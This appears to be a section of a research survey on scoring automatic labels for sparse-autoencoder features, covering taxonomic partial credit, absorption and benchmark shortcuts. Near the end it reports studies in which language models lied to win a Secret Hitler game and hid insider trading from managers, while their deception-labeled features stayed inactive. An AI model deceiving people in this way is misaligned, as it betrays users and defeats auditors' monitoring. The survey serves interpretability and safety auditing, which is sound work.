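Features can depart from a taxonomy in two well-known ways. In feature splitting, an SAE spreads one concept over several features. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a bird's striped belly, which an SAE might represent with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. In absorption, a general feature doesn't activate on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific feature activates instead. For example, an SAE with features for several dog breeds might have a "dog" feature that doesn't activate on poodles. Training an SAE to keep few features active encourages absorption, because the "dog" feature is unnecessary if the poodle feature also carries the information that a poodle is a dog.

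Splitting a concept across several features does little harm to a taxonomic score if the split follows the taxonomy. Suppose four features together track lies told to the user, and one of them is active only on lies about prices. That feature sits one level below "lie told to the user" in the taxonomy. The scorer only has to use the narrower concept as the reference, since otherwise the correct label would get a Wu–Palmer score of 0.86. But if the four features divide the lies arbitrarily, none of them has a position in the taxonomy. The label "lie told to the user" would probably match the reference for all four and earn full credit, although each feature misses about three quarters of the lies.

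Absorption is worse for an auditor. Suppose a feature is active on every untruth except lies told to the user, which activate a separate feature. The closest concept in the tree is "untruth", so a scorer would probably use it as the reference and give the label "untruth" full credit. The label's IoU would also be high, at 0.94, because only one untruth in 16 is a lie told to the user. But an auditor who monitored this feature for lies to the user would never catch one. The explainer's label is unlikely to mention the exception, because the explainer is given only texts that activate the feature.

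Kim and colleagues describe an example from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked faithful on its own, and an expert noticed the odd boundary only by comparing the two features.

### What a hierarchy of features would need

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) lists seven requirements for a hierarchy of features and a way to measure each. In the table, the parent is the more general feature of a pair and the child is the more specific one.

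| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Similarity of the inputs that activate a feature |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of pairs in which the parent's inputs are less alike than the child's |
| Sibling similarity | Similarity between the inputs of different children of one parent |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as active as the child when both are active |
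| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its most active child's, when any child is active |

Ordinary, or hard, absorption lowers activation implication because the parent is inactive when the child is active. Grandien and colleagues also describe soft absorption, where the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger, which lowers dominance and correlation.

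They trained six types of SAE on the image representations of CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. Only one type, H-SAE, has an explicit hierarchy. For the others, they linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by strength. This rule excluded pairs with a lot of hard absorption, so the results probably look better than they would for all related features.

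For CLIP, about a third of the features in a standard SAE (2,120 of 6,144) fit into a hierarchy, mostly one with two levels. Parents were usually more abstract than their children, and siblings were similar. But the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent, and an active parent rarely had an active child. In H-SAE, parents and children were reliably active together, as its design requires, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

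The best results came from a type of Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct its input at several levels of sparsity at once. It placed 3,341 features, 1,147 of them at depth 3 or below. Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but still showed soft absorption. The pattern was similar for all three image models, which Grandien and colleagues take as a sign that SAE training causes most of the problem.

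Scores such as Wu–Palmer similarity give siblings more credit the deeper they are in the taxonomy, so they are poorly suited to a shallow hierarchy. If most features form only two levels, that extra credit reflects the detail WordNet's lexicographers added rather than anything about the network.

Even the deeper hierarchy differed from a human one. It placed angels under birds, probably because of their wings, and swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP learned from images with captions, so it groups some things that share only a word. Eggs appeared under chickens, although an egg is not a kind of chicken. Grandien and colleagues allow such links, since they also count a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis. A set of features could therefore meet all seven requirements without forming the "is a kind of" hierarchy that taxonomic scores use.

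### Hypernyms among features

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat concepts and features as sets of inputs, so they can check directly whether one lies inside another. They gave a Gemma 2 model 168,964 words and word pieces, each after a prompt about first letters, and studied 36 SAEs of the model.

They began with the features and, for each one, found the smallest other feature that was active on at least 70% of the same tokens. They then tested whether this larger feature represented a hypernym. A language model wrote a rule for each feature, and a pair passed if the larger feature's rule accepted the smaller feature's tokens and the smaller feature's rule rejected the larger feature's remaining tokens.

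| Tokens that activate the larger feature | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

When Zhang and colleagues swapped the larger feature in each pair for an unrelated one of the same size, no pair passed. Specific features can therefore form a hierarchy that people would recognize, such as features for Reuters and CNN inside one for news media. But of the features that lay inside another, 87% were inside a very broad one, which was rarely a hypernym of the narrower feature.

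Starting from human concepts gave a much worse result. Zhang and colleagues took 1,614 pairs in which one concept contains the other, such as words that begin with "s" and words that begin with "st". In each SAE, they represented a concept by the smallest feature active on at least 70% of its tokens. The narrower concept's feature lay inside the broader concept's in only 0.8% of cases. Both concepts had the same feature in 39% of cases, and in 29% they had different features, neither inside the other. In most of the rest, the broader concept had no usable feature.

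Letter features tend to track a letter near the start of a word, so the feature for "b" is also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Words that begin with "tw" may then end up under "w" instead of "t". The problem extends beyond spelling. Lists of related words, such as weekdays, often had their own features, but in 60% of cases these lay outside the feature for the broader group, such as time. For random subsets of the group, the figure was 13%. Giving the label "time" partial credit for a weekday feature therefore relies on a link that the features often lack.

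Absorption was also less orderly than in the example of dogs and poodles. None of the 7,067 absorbing features that Zhang and colleagues found lay inside the general feature it replaced. One general feature for "s" missed 682 test tokens that begin with the letter. Another feature absorbed 306 of them, but it responded to "st" anywhere in a word, including in "estanding", and only 56% of its tokens began with "s". The two features overlapped in a way that no tree could represent by placing one above the other.

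Exceptions are also hard to describe. For 120 pairs of features that were often active together, a language model wrote rules to describe the tokens that activated both features and those that activated only one. Its rules fitted well for 31% of the sets of tokens that activated both, but for only 1% to 4% of the sets that activated one, where they were no better than chance on average. This suggests that "dog, except the breeds with their own features" would be difficult to recognize from examples, although the pairs were not chosen for absorption.

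How closely features follow a hierarchy also depends on the SAE's settings. One set of SAEs had about 65,000 features each. With 40 active features per token, the probability that a letter's general feature was active when a more specific one was active was 0.41. It rose to 0.91 with 160 active features per token and 0.99 with 640. But at 640, the general feature covered at least half the words for an average of nine letters, so it no longer represented a single letter.

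This evidence comes from single words, with thresholds that the researchers set by hand. We can infer little from it about whether features for deception would nest properly, but it is a reason not to assume that they would.

### Matching a concept to several features

If a concept is split, a scorer can compare it with a set of features. Klotz and colleagues build such a set for each attribute that people have annotated in images:

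1. Choose the feature that best matches the attribute, with precision counting for more than recall.
2. Set aside the images that activate this feature, and choose the feature that best matches the remaining ones.
3. Continue until another feature no longer improves the fit or the set reaches its maximum size.

A set of features counts as active if any feature in it is active. Such sets fitted the annotations better than single features did for all four types of SAE tested. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features for each of 312 bird attributes in one SAE, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten.

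This method works well if an SAE has split a concept into parts, such as dogs into breeds. It works less well for the attribute "striped belly", because "stripes or belly" also covers striped wings and plain bellies. A label for that attribute would need both features to be active together.

Klotz and colleagues then test each set on their pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird's breast pattern. Their score is

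$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the set for the added attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. A good set switches on when its attribute appears and off when it disappears. For everyday scenes, the researchers only removed objects, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero. The test isn't perfect, since a blind check suggests that about one in ten of the edited bird images that an automatic filter had passed was faulty.

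Larger dictionaries could fit the annotations better while doing worse on this test. For a standard SAE trained on bird images, the fit improved up to 2,048 features, even after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the fit of an untrained SAE. But the TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, it declined at large sizes for three of the four SAE types. The exception, Matryoshka SAEs, scored best at 2,048 features but had lower scores overall. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

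A reference label taken from annotations could therefore become less reliable as the dictionary grows, even though the match looks better. A taxonomic score would then measure the distance to a concept that the features don't depend on.

### Training an SAE to follow a taxonomy

Another solution is to build the taxonomy into the SAE. *TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one SAE for each level of the taxonomy and stacks them. The first takes the language model's activations as input and has a designated feature for each of the narrowest concepts, such as "cow". The next takes the first one's reconstruction as input and has features for hypernyms, such as "mammal". During training, the method sums the probabilities that the level below gives to each hypernym's hyponyms, and the hypernym with the largest total becomes the target. This trains the "mammal" feature to be active whenever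 the "cow" feature is.

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with two taxonomies, one of animals and one of biographical facts. They compared TaxoSAE with ordinary SAEs, choosing for each concept the feature that stood out most on questions about it. On biographical questions about middle-level concepts, which the SAEs never saw in training, TaxoSAE identified the right hypernym 92.0% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the chosen features. On questions about 24 new animals, it identified the right class 63.9% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the chosen features.

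The designated features also affected the model's answers. When the researchers suppressed one, accuracy on questions about its concept fell to between 0% and 2%, while accuracy on other questions stayed at 91% or higher. Suppressing "mammal", for example, should stop the model from answering questions about cows but not about eagles.

These features have a known position in a taxonomy, so a taxonomic score would make sense for them. But Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about the same hypernyms, so the results don't show that models normally organize knowledge this way. The taxonomies were also small, with 18 concepts each at the lowest level. On questions about the two broadest animal categories themselves, TaxoSAE was right 50.6% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

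An auditor would also need to know in advance which concepts to include. Each SAE in the stack has about 10,000 other features with no designated concept, and a form of deception that nobody thought to include could end up among them.

### Failures with no position in a taxonomy

Kim and colleagues sort features into five categories, one for features whose labels describe them well and four for different kinds of failure. The table shows where a taxonomic score would have problems.

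| Category | Meaning | Position in a taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels fit the activating texts | Often available |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept without a clear boundary | None for either feature |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a shared spelling or word part | Seldom available for what is missing |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic, domain or tone | Sometimes for a topic, seldom for a tone |
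| Noisy activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | None |

A label that misses syntax may still fit in a taxonomy. If an explainer labeled the "gu-" feature "tropical plants and fashion brands", because of "guarana" and "gucci", WordNet would have a position for both halves but not for the correct label, so the distance between the two labels would be meaningless. Missed context causes a different problem. A tree of speech acts has no single branch for sarcasm, because sarcasm applies to insults and compliments as well as apologies. If a feature is active only on sarcastic apologies, the label "apology" therefore misses a distinction that the tree doesn't represent, even though it looks only slightly too broad.

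Noisy features are the most common failure. Three experts used Kim and colleagues' system to sort 16,384 features, and each classed 43% to 47% as noisy and 45% to 51% as well explained. A scorer who assigned reference labels to the noisy features would be giving partial credit for coming close to a correct label that doesn't exist.

The counts are rough. Each expert categorized about 100 features by hand, and a classifier categorized the rest based on those judgments. The classifier had low accuracy on a reference set, though most of the cases in that set were difficult. The number of features with missed syntax ranged from 70 to 1,187, depending on the expert. Incoherent splitting looked rare, at 18 to 57 features, but the experts examined only pairs with similar directions in the SAE's decoder. Zhang and colleagues found that features nested inside one another had nearly perpendicular directions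 in the encoder, so a search based on direction may miss many related pairs.

### Why human taxonomies still matter

The best argument for taxonomic scoring is that the reader of a label is human. Someone who reads "fiction" on the lie feature forms a mistaken belief, and that belief consists of human concepts, however the network arranges its features. The reader doesn't learn that a real person is being deceived, which counts as missing information, and wrongly expects a story, which counts as extra information. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the network has a feature for "intentional untruth", because the score depends on what a reader would understand from the label.

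This argument holds when the reference label describes the feature well. It fails for the feature that is active on every untruth except lies told to the user. The label "untruth" gets full credit because it matches the reference, but it leads readers to wrongly expect the feature to respond to lies told to the user. The score only measures how much a label misleads readers compared with the reference, so it can't detect an error that both share.

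A taxonomy can still help find such errors because it lists the narrower concepts that a label implies. For "untruth", a tester could check separately whether the feature is active on lies told to the user, fiction and honest mistakes. Recall would be 1 for fiction and honest mistakes but 0 for lies told to the user, a gap that can't be seen from the overall IoU of 0.94.

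## How much partial credit does an uninformed label earn?

Suppose a program labels every feature "untruth" without looking at the features. Exact matching gives it no credit unless "untruth" is a reference label, but graded scores can give it a lot. The score an uninformed labeler gets is the floor, and a method's score means little until we know how far it is above that floor.

### The floor on the invented tree

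The table shows how much credit the label "untruth" earns on each of four equally common example features. Their reference labels are "lie told to the user", "fiction", "honest mistake" and "news report".

| Reference label | Exact match | Cut at depth 1 | Wu–Palmer | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| fiction | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| honest mistake | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
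| news report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The Wu–Palmer scores use a root depth of 0. A root depth of 1 raises the average for the same labels from 0.42 to 0.63.

To compare scores with different floors, we can rescale them. If $S$ is a method's average score and $F$ is the floor, the corrected score is

$$S_{\text{corr}} = \frac{S-F}{1-F}$$

This rescaled score is 1 for a perfect method, 0 for one that only matches the uninformed labeler, and negative for one that does worse. With the floors in the table, a raw score of 0.80 stays at 0.80 for exact matching but falls to 0.66 for Wu–Palmer, 0.61 for Lin and 0.20 after a cut at depth 1.

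### Choosing the uninformed labeler

A program that always answers "intentional untruth" scores higher than one that always answers "untruth", with 0.53 on Wu–Palmer and 0.55 on Lin. If the "untruth" scores are the baseline, the "intentional untruth" program appears to have some skill, even though it also ignores the features.

Another option is to shuffle a method's own labels among the features, as in the calculation of chance agreement for coarser categories. If $P(c)$ is again the share of its labels that are $c$, and $\bar{S}(c)$ is the average score from giving every feature the label $c$, the expected score after shuffling is

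$$F_{\text{shuffle}} = \sum_c P(c)\,\bar{S}(c)$$

Correcting exact-match scores with this floor gives Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators. The floor is a weighted average of what each label would earn if the method always gave that label, so it can't be higher than the score of the best single label.

The next table compares the two floors on the same four features. The shuffled labels are the correct ones in random order. The last two rows again assume an error-free judge, random negatives, and features that are active on exactly the texts their reference labels cover.

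| Measure | Best single label | Shuffled labels | A score of 0.80, corrected with the best single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Cut at depth 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Wu–Palmer | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Lin | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Detection (balanced accuracy) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

Detection gives an uninformed label the most credit of the measures compared here. The label "untruth" scores 0.77, compared with 0.50 for random guessing, because it fits every activating text for three of the four features and only a minority of the inactive texts.

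The minimum score to beat should be that of the best single label, since a method that can't beat it is no more useful than giving every feature that label. The best label can differ between measures, so the scorer has to find it separately for each one, and should do so on features outside the test set, because some label will do well by luck on a small set. Shuffling the labels among features is still a useful second check, since it tests whether the labels fit their particular features.

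### Copying a neighbor's label

Li and colleagues used copied labels as a baseline, and the score these labels received can serve as a rough floor for a language-model judge. The copied labels scored 58.5 out of 100 and the trained model scored 76.2. Rescaled so that 58.5 counts as 0 and 100 counts as 1, the trained model's corrected score is only 0.43.

Copying isn't really uninformed, though, because it uses the feature's direction in activation space to find the closest direction that already has a label. Its score also depends on how many labeled features it can copy from. With 0.8% of the training features, it earned only about 55% as much, or roughly 32 points. Copying is better treated as a baseline that methods using more compute ought to beat.

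Some of the 58.5 points may come from matching the references' style. Li and colleagues also tested SelfIE, which inserts a feature's direction into a language model and prompts the model to define it, without extra training. The judge gave SelfIE 40.1 points, far fewer than copying, but SelfIE's labels were slightly better at predicting activations, with a correlation of 0.36 against 0.34. SelfIE had the advantage that the researchers kept the best of five attempts. Still, copied labels come from Neuronpedia, as the references do, so they probably share phrasing and a typical level of detail that a judge could reward. Giving each feature the label of a randomly chosen one would show how many points this similarity adds, but the main comparison doesn't include that test.

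### Scores earned without reading the label

Tests on activations can also have a high floor because the test items may give away the answer. Chen trained a small language model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's stored excerpts activate a feature. On 100 new features, its predictions correlated with activations at an average of 0.526 when it had the labels. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83% of that.

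This is possible because Neuronpedia cuts most excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of activating excerpts. A rule that always picks the middle token scores 0.716 on the same 100 features, more than the trained model scores even with the labels.

Fuzzing has a different shortcut, which is to count the marked tokens. The software marks only fairly strong activations in activating excerpts, but it uses the number of all active tokens to decide how many tokens to mark in inactive excerpts. Inactive excerpts therefore have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating ones, so counting marks can beat language models that read the label. The most accurate version of this rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive excerpts have, but a version that uses only the visible marks still had a balanced accuracy of 0.902 on 500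 new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL neurons allow a third shortcut, because the files list the five most strongly activating excerpts first. Predicting activation throughout those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this shortcut to get its score.

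Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only under two conditions. The scorer must beat the best rule that ignores the label, and it must stop beating that rule when it gets another feature's label instead. The paper recommends four checks:

1. Report the score of the best label-free rule beside every other score.
2. Cut excerpts at random positions, so that the strongest activation can be anywhere. Include the special token that marks the beginning of a text, because activations can be badly wrong without it.
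3. Choose the marks in inactive excerpts from the same distribution as those in activating ones.
4. When a score is a correlation over several excerpts, report separately how well the scorer predicts differences between tokens within an excerpt.

The correction formula cannot replace fixing the items. With the mark-counting rule's 0.969 as the floor, the language models' 0.838 becomes −4.2, which is not a useful measure of how well they read labels. When Chen matched the marks instead, the rules that use only marks fell to about 0.50, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the language models, changed by only 0.001. It had apparently not relied on the shortcut, although doing so could have raised its score.

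Labels carry information when the items are clean. On excerpts cut at random positions, Jev, a commercial model, had a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

### Random networks and untrained autoencoders

Researchers also use label scores to compare SAEs. The natural baseline for this comparison is a network or an SAE that has learned little or nothing.

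In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting models, and labeled 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), fuzzing scores for the random version overlapped with those for the trained one. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it appeared. In smaller models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

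The labels could still be correct, because a random network responds consistently to each word. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on "Paris", and "the word Paris" is then a correct label. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider range of tokens, while those in random models were still mostly active on one or a few. The label scores didn't reflect this difference. A random network is therefore a good baseline for testing whether an SAE has found something the model learned, but not for testing whether a label is correct.

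Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model but kept parts of the SAE close to random. In one version, they kept each feature's decoder direction, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activations, near its random starting point. A language model then used the labels to predict which texts activated each feature. It was right 88% of the time on average, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE.

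That result is less damaging than it looks. The directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so the learned part of a direction could be up to three quarters as long as the random part. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was also trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. They present their baselines as a criticism of current evaluation, not of SAEs in general.

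Klotz and colleagues build this kind of baseline into their score for matching features to human annotations by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The untrained score rises steadily between 128 and 4,096 features because a larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match, so without the subtraction, larger SAEs would get credit just for their size.

They don't divide by one minus the floor, which can matter when floors differ. Suppose a small SAE scores 0.30 with a floor of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.45 with a floor of 0.27. Subtracting the floor puts the small SAE ahead, 0.20 to 0.18, but then dividing by one minus the floor puts the large one ahead, 0.25 to 0.22.

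Uninformed baselines score so high on some measures that correcting for them makes little sense. Klotz and colleagues tested one such measure, CKNNA, which checks whether inputs keep the same neighbors after passing through the SAE, and found that untrained SAEs scored higher than trained ones. Untrained SAEs scored nearly zero on the team's own test, which uses pairs of edited images, so that test hardly needs a correction.

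### Does the floor change the ranking?

If all methods share the same floor, correcting for it can't change their ranking, because the corrected score always rises with the original score. It only shows how much of each score an uninformed labeler would have earned. The correction also scales random variation and the differences between methods by the same factor, so it doesn't make those differences any more certain.

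Two methods can switch rank if each has its own floor. Suppose one method labels all four features in the example "intentional untruth". Another labels the lie and honest-mistake features correctly but swaps "fiction" and "news report". The first method's Wu–Palmer score is 0.53 and the second's is 0.50. Shuffling the first method's labels changes nothing, so its corrected score is 0. The second method's floor is 0.43, so its corrected score is 0.12, which puts it ahead. This is a good reason to report the shuffled floor even if the best single label sets the main floor.

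Evidence from published rankings is limited. Chen compared Jev's scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on clean ones, and got a rank correlation of 0.73. A preregistered test didn't show that the middle-token shortcut changed the ranking. But the test was weak, since it also detected nothing in 200 trials in which Chen planted a similar shortcut in half of the features.

Paulo and colleagues' comparison of two SAEs held up better. They had reported fuzzing scores 0.03 higher for a dictionary of 131,000 features than for one of 16,000. The mark-counting rule scored about 0.03 higher on the smaller dictionary, so this shortcut could not have produced the larger dictionary's higher score. Matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004.

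The choice of examples can make rankings unreliable, regardless of the floor. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new activating examples from the same text, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as expected by chance. For simulation, in which a language model uses the label to predict the strength of each activation, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in scores in the smaller model, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Labels for the same feature stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot, so similar wording did not indicate a stable score.

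Repeating a test with new examples can reveal this instability, but not a high floor. Chen points out that a shortcut present in every version of a test adds no variation. A score can therefore be perfectly repeatable even if a rule that doesn't use the label would earn most of it.

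## When does partial credit hide a mislabeled safety-relevant feature?

Partial credit is most misleading when a label earns most of the points but leads its reader to the wrong decision. An auditor who sees the label "fiction" on the lie feature will probably assume the feature is about stories and move on. "Untruth" is vague, but it gives the auditor a reason to read the texts that activate the feature, and those texts would reveal the lies. Correcting for the floor doesn't help, because the same correction applies to both labels.

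### "Fiction" or "untruth"

The table shows how five scores from the invented tree treat the two labels when the correct one is "lie told to the user".

| Score | "fiction" | "untruth" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Cut at depth 2 | 1 | 0 | fiction |
| Wu–Palmer | 0.67 | 0.50 | fiction |
| Lin | 0.60 | 0.50 | fiction |
| IoU | 0 | 0.06 | untruth |

Wu–Palmer, Lin similarity and the cut at depth 2 all give a higher score to the label that would mislead an auditor, and exact matching gives both labels zero. Of these five scores, only IoU ranks the labels as an auditor would, but the 0.06 difference between them would be easy to miss.

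The ranking partly depends on the extra level in the invented tree. In WordNet, lies and fiction sit directly under "falsehood" (a synonym of "untruth"). For a lie feature, the vague label "falsehood" gets a Wu–Palmer score of 0.91 there, and "fiction" gets 0.83. The order is now right, but "fiction" still gets most of the credit.

WordNet also has a literary sense of "fiction", which shares only "communication" and the levels above it with "lie", and so scores 0.33. In an explainer's label, "fiction" probably refers to stories, but a scorer who takes the highest similarity over all senses would still give it 0.83.

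Language models may also read feature labels. In one experiment in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, researchers gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash only the ID number and Neuronpedia label of each feature and asked which features were related to safety. The model would probably have left out a lie feature labeled "fiction", however much partial credit the label had earned.

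In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), a language model also reads Neuronpedia's labels, but only to check features that the method has already identified, which is safer. In the researchers' tests, amplifying safety features reduced toxic output on harmful prompts by up to 32%, and suppressing them increased it. These results support the group of features as a whole but don't confirm each label.

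### Opposites

A label that means the opposite of the correct one can be harmless or worse than the label "fiction", depending on how people use it. Someone searching for features related to honesty would find a dishonesty feature labeled "honesty", read its activating texts and notice the mistake. But someone who amplified that feature to make a model more honest could make it less honest.

There is no settled way to score the similarity of opposites. *The connection between Adjectives and Qualities in WordNet* cites the linguist Alan Cruse's observation that the meanings of antonyms feel both as close and as far apart as possible, but a single score can't represent both.

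In WordNet, the choice depends on how the lexicographers arranged the branches. The part of the hierarchy below combines *en honesty (n, attribute)* and related entries from ConceptNet, which includes WordNet's links, with *immorality* from Visual Thesaurus. Each concept's depth is in brackets.

```
quality (3)
├── morality (4)
│   └── righteousness (5)
│       └── honesty (6)
└── immorality (4)
    └── unrighteousness (5)
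        └── dishonesty (6)
```

"Honesty" and "dishonesty" have no common ancestor below "quality", so their Wu–Palmer similarity is 0.50. "Truth" (meaning a true statement) and "falsehood" are both at depth 5, directly under "statement", so their similarity is 0.80. The second pair isn't obviously closer in meaning, but it scores higher because WordNet gives truth and falsehood a shared parent and puts virtues and vices in parallel branches.

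An irrelevant label can score higher than the 0.50 that "honesty" gets for a dishonesty feature. A Stanford knowledge base that uses the same hierarchy puts "stain" under "appearance", another kind of quality, so "stain" would get 0.55. WordNet links many antonyms directly, so a scorer could use those links to find opposites and report them separately.

Labels such as "honest" and "deceptive" cause a different problem, because WordNet has no hypernyms for adjectives. It organizes adjectives by antonymy and similarity instead, as *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models* (2025) explains. The scorer has to turn these labels into nouns before any path or ancestor measure will work.

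Text embeddings can also confuse opposites, because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) added information about contrasting words to an early word-vector model to help it distinguish antonyms from synonyms. Newer models may do better, but anyone using one to score safety labels should first test it on pairs like "honesty" and "dishonesty".

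Activations can make the difference much clearer. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's SAE features under truthful and deceptive instructions and selected the two that differed most in each layer. On a set of true and false claims, the layer 16 features were active almost only under truthful instructions, while the layer 32 features were active mostly under deceptive ones. Swapping the labels "truthful instruction" and "deceptive instruction" on such features would reduce IoU almost to zero. These features may track the instruction more than the act of lying, so "deception" could itself be a near miss for the layer 32 features.

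### How averages dilute the error

Suppose a method labels 1,000 features. It gets 700 exactly right and gives the other 300 a sibling of the correct label, worth 0.6 on a graded score. Only 20 of the 1,000 features are safety-relevant, and all 20 are mislabeled. The table shows the effect of correcting these 20 labels or 21 ordinary ones instead.

| Labels | Exact match | Graded credit | Correct safety-relevant labels |
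|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0 of 20 |
| 20 safety-relevant labels corrected | 0.72 | 0.888 | 20 of 20 |
| 21 ordinary labels corrected | 0.721 | 0.8884 | 0 of 20 |

If a share $s$ of features is safety-relevant and a near miss earns credit $c$, correcting all the safety-relevant near misses raises the average by

$$\Delta = s\,(1-c)$$

With $s = 0.02$, the gain is 0.02 under exact matching and 0.008 with a credit of 0.6. Both scores rise slightly more if the method instead improves on 21 features that don't matter to auditors.

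Most of this dilution comes from averaging, so exact matching has the same problem. When every wrong label gets 0.6, the graded score is 0.6 plus 0.4 times the exact-match score, so the two always rank methods in the same order. The graded score is still more misleading about how much work remains, because an exact-match score of 0.70 becomes 0.88, which looks close to finished.

Partial credit can do further harm when some near misses earn more than others. Suppose all 20 safety-relevant features track lies told to the user, and an update changes their labels from "untruth" to "fiction". An auditor is now more likely to overlook each of these features, but average Lin similarity rises by 0.002. Accuracy after a cut at depth 2 rises by 0.02, the same gain that correcting all 20 labels would produce under exact matching.

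### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, features labeled as deception-related were mostly inactive while a model lied. The researchers adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players hide their loyalties. They gave each model an invented transcript that stops in the sixth round, just before the model speaks. The model is secretly the Fascist leader and wins if the others elect it president. Two players ask directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon a liar. The model can lie, or admit its role and probably lose.

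All 38 models lied at least once, including in versions of the game without political parties, such as snails against slugs. Many models played only a few games, so their individual rates are uncertain. Grok 3, which had the lowest rate, lied in two of ten games.

The researchers then used GemmaScope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, to see which features were active during the lies.

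| Feature | Label | Activity during the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | mostly inactive |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | mostly inactive |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | mostly inactive |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | mostly inactive |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | reliably active |

The four inactive features also stayed inactive on selected examples from another study, in which a model acting as a stockbroker hides insider trading from its managers.

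If the reference label were "lie", a score based on meaning would probably be higher for "deception and manipulation" than for "secrecy in interactions". But in this game, only the secrecy label would have led an auditor to an active feature.

The researchers also tried to control lying in another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, by turning more than 100 of its features up or down, including one labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model usually kept lying or stopped making sense. When they applied the same procedure to a feature for bananas, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

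### Why the deception features may have been inactive

*The Secret Agenda* suggests that the automatic labels may be inaccurate, or that the SAEs may not have captured how the model lies. Another possibility is that the labels are broader than their features. A feature that is active on words like "betrayed" and "deceived" could easily get the label "deception and betrayal", but a model that lies about its role has no reason to use those words. The label would then reasonably describe text about deception, and would mislead only an auditor who expected the feature to also be active when the model itself deceives.

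This kind of error is hard to catch with any of the scores. If the reference label comes from the same texts as the proposed label, both will be "deception" and the match will earn full credit. The label will also do well on activation tests unless they include lies that don't mention lying. Absorption could have a similar effect if a narrower feature activates in its place when a lie occurs in a game.

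The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the features may also have been inactive because the model treated its speech as a move in a game. In that case, "fiction" might describe its state better than "deception". The researchers acknowledge that this instruction rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception.

The secrecy feature is weak evidence too, because the prompt repeatedly mentions secret loyalties and hidden roles. The feature may have responded to these words rather than to the lie. Comparing these games with ones in which the model has the same secret role but tells the truth could test this. The researchers list additional control conditions as future work.

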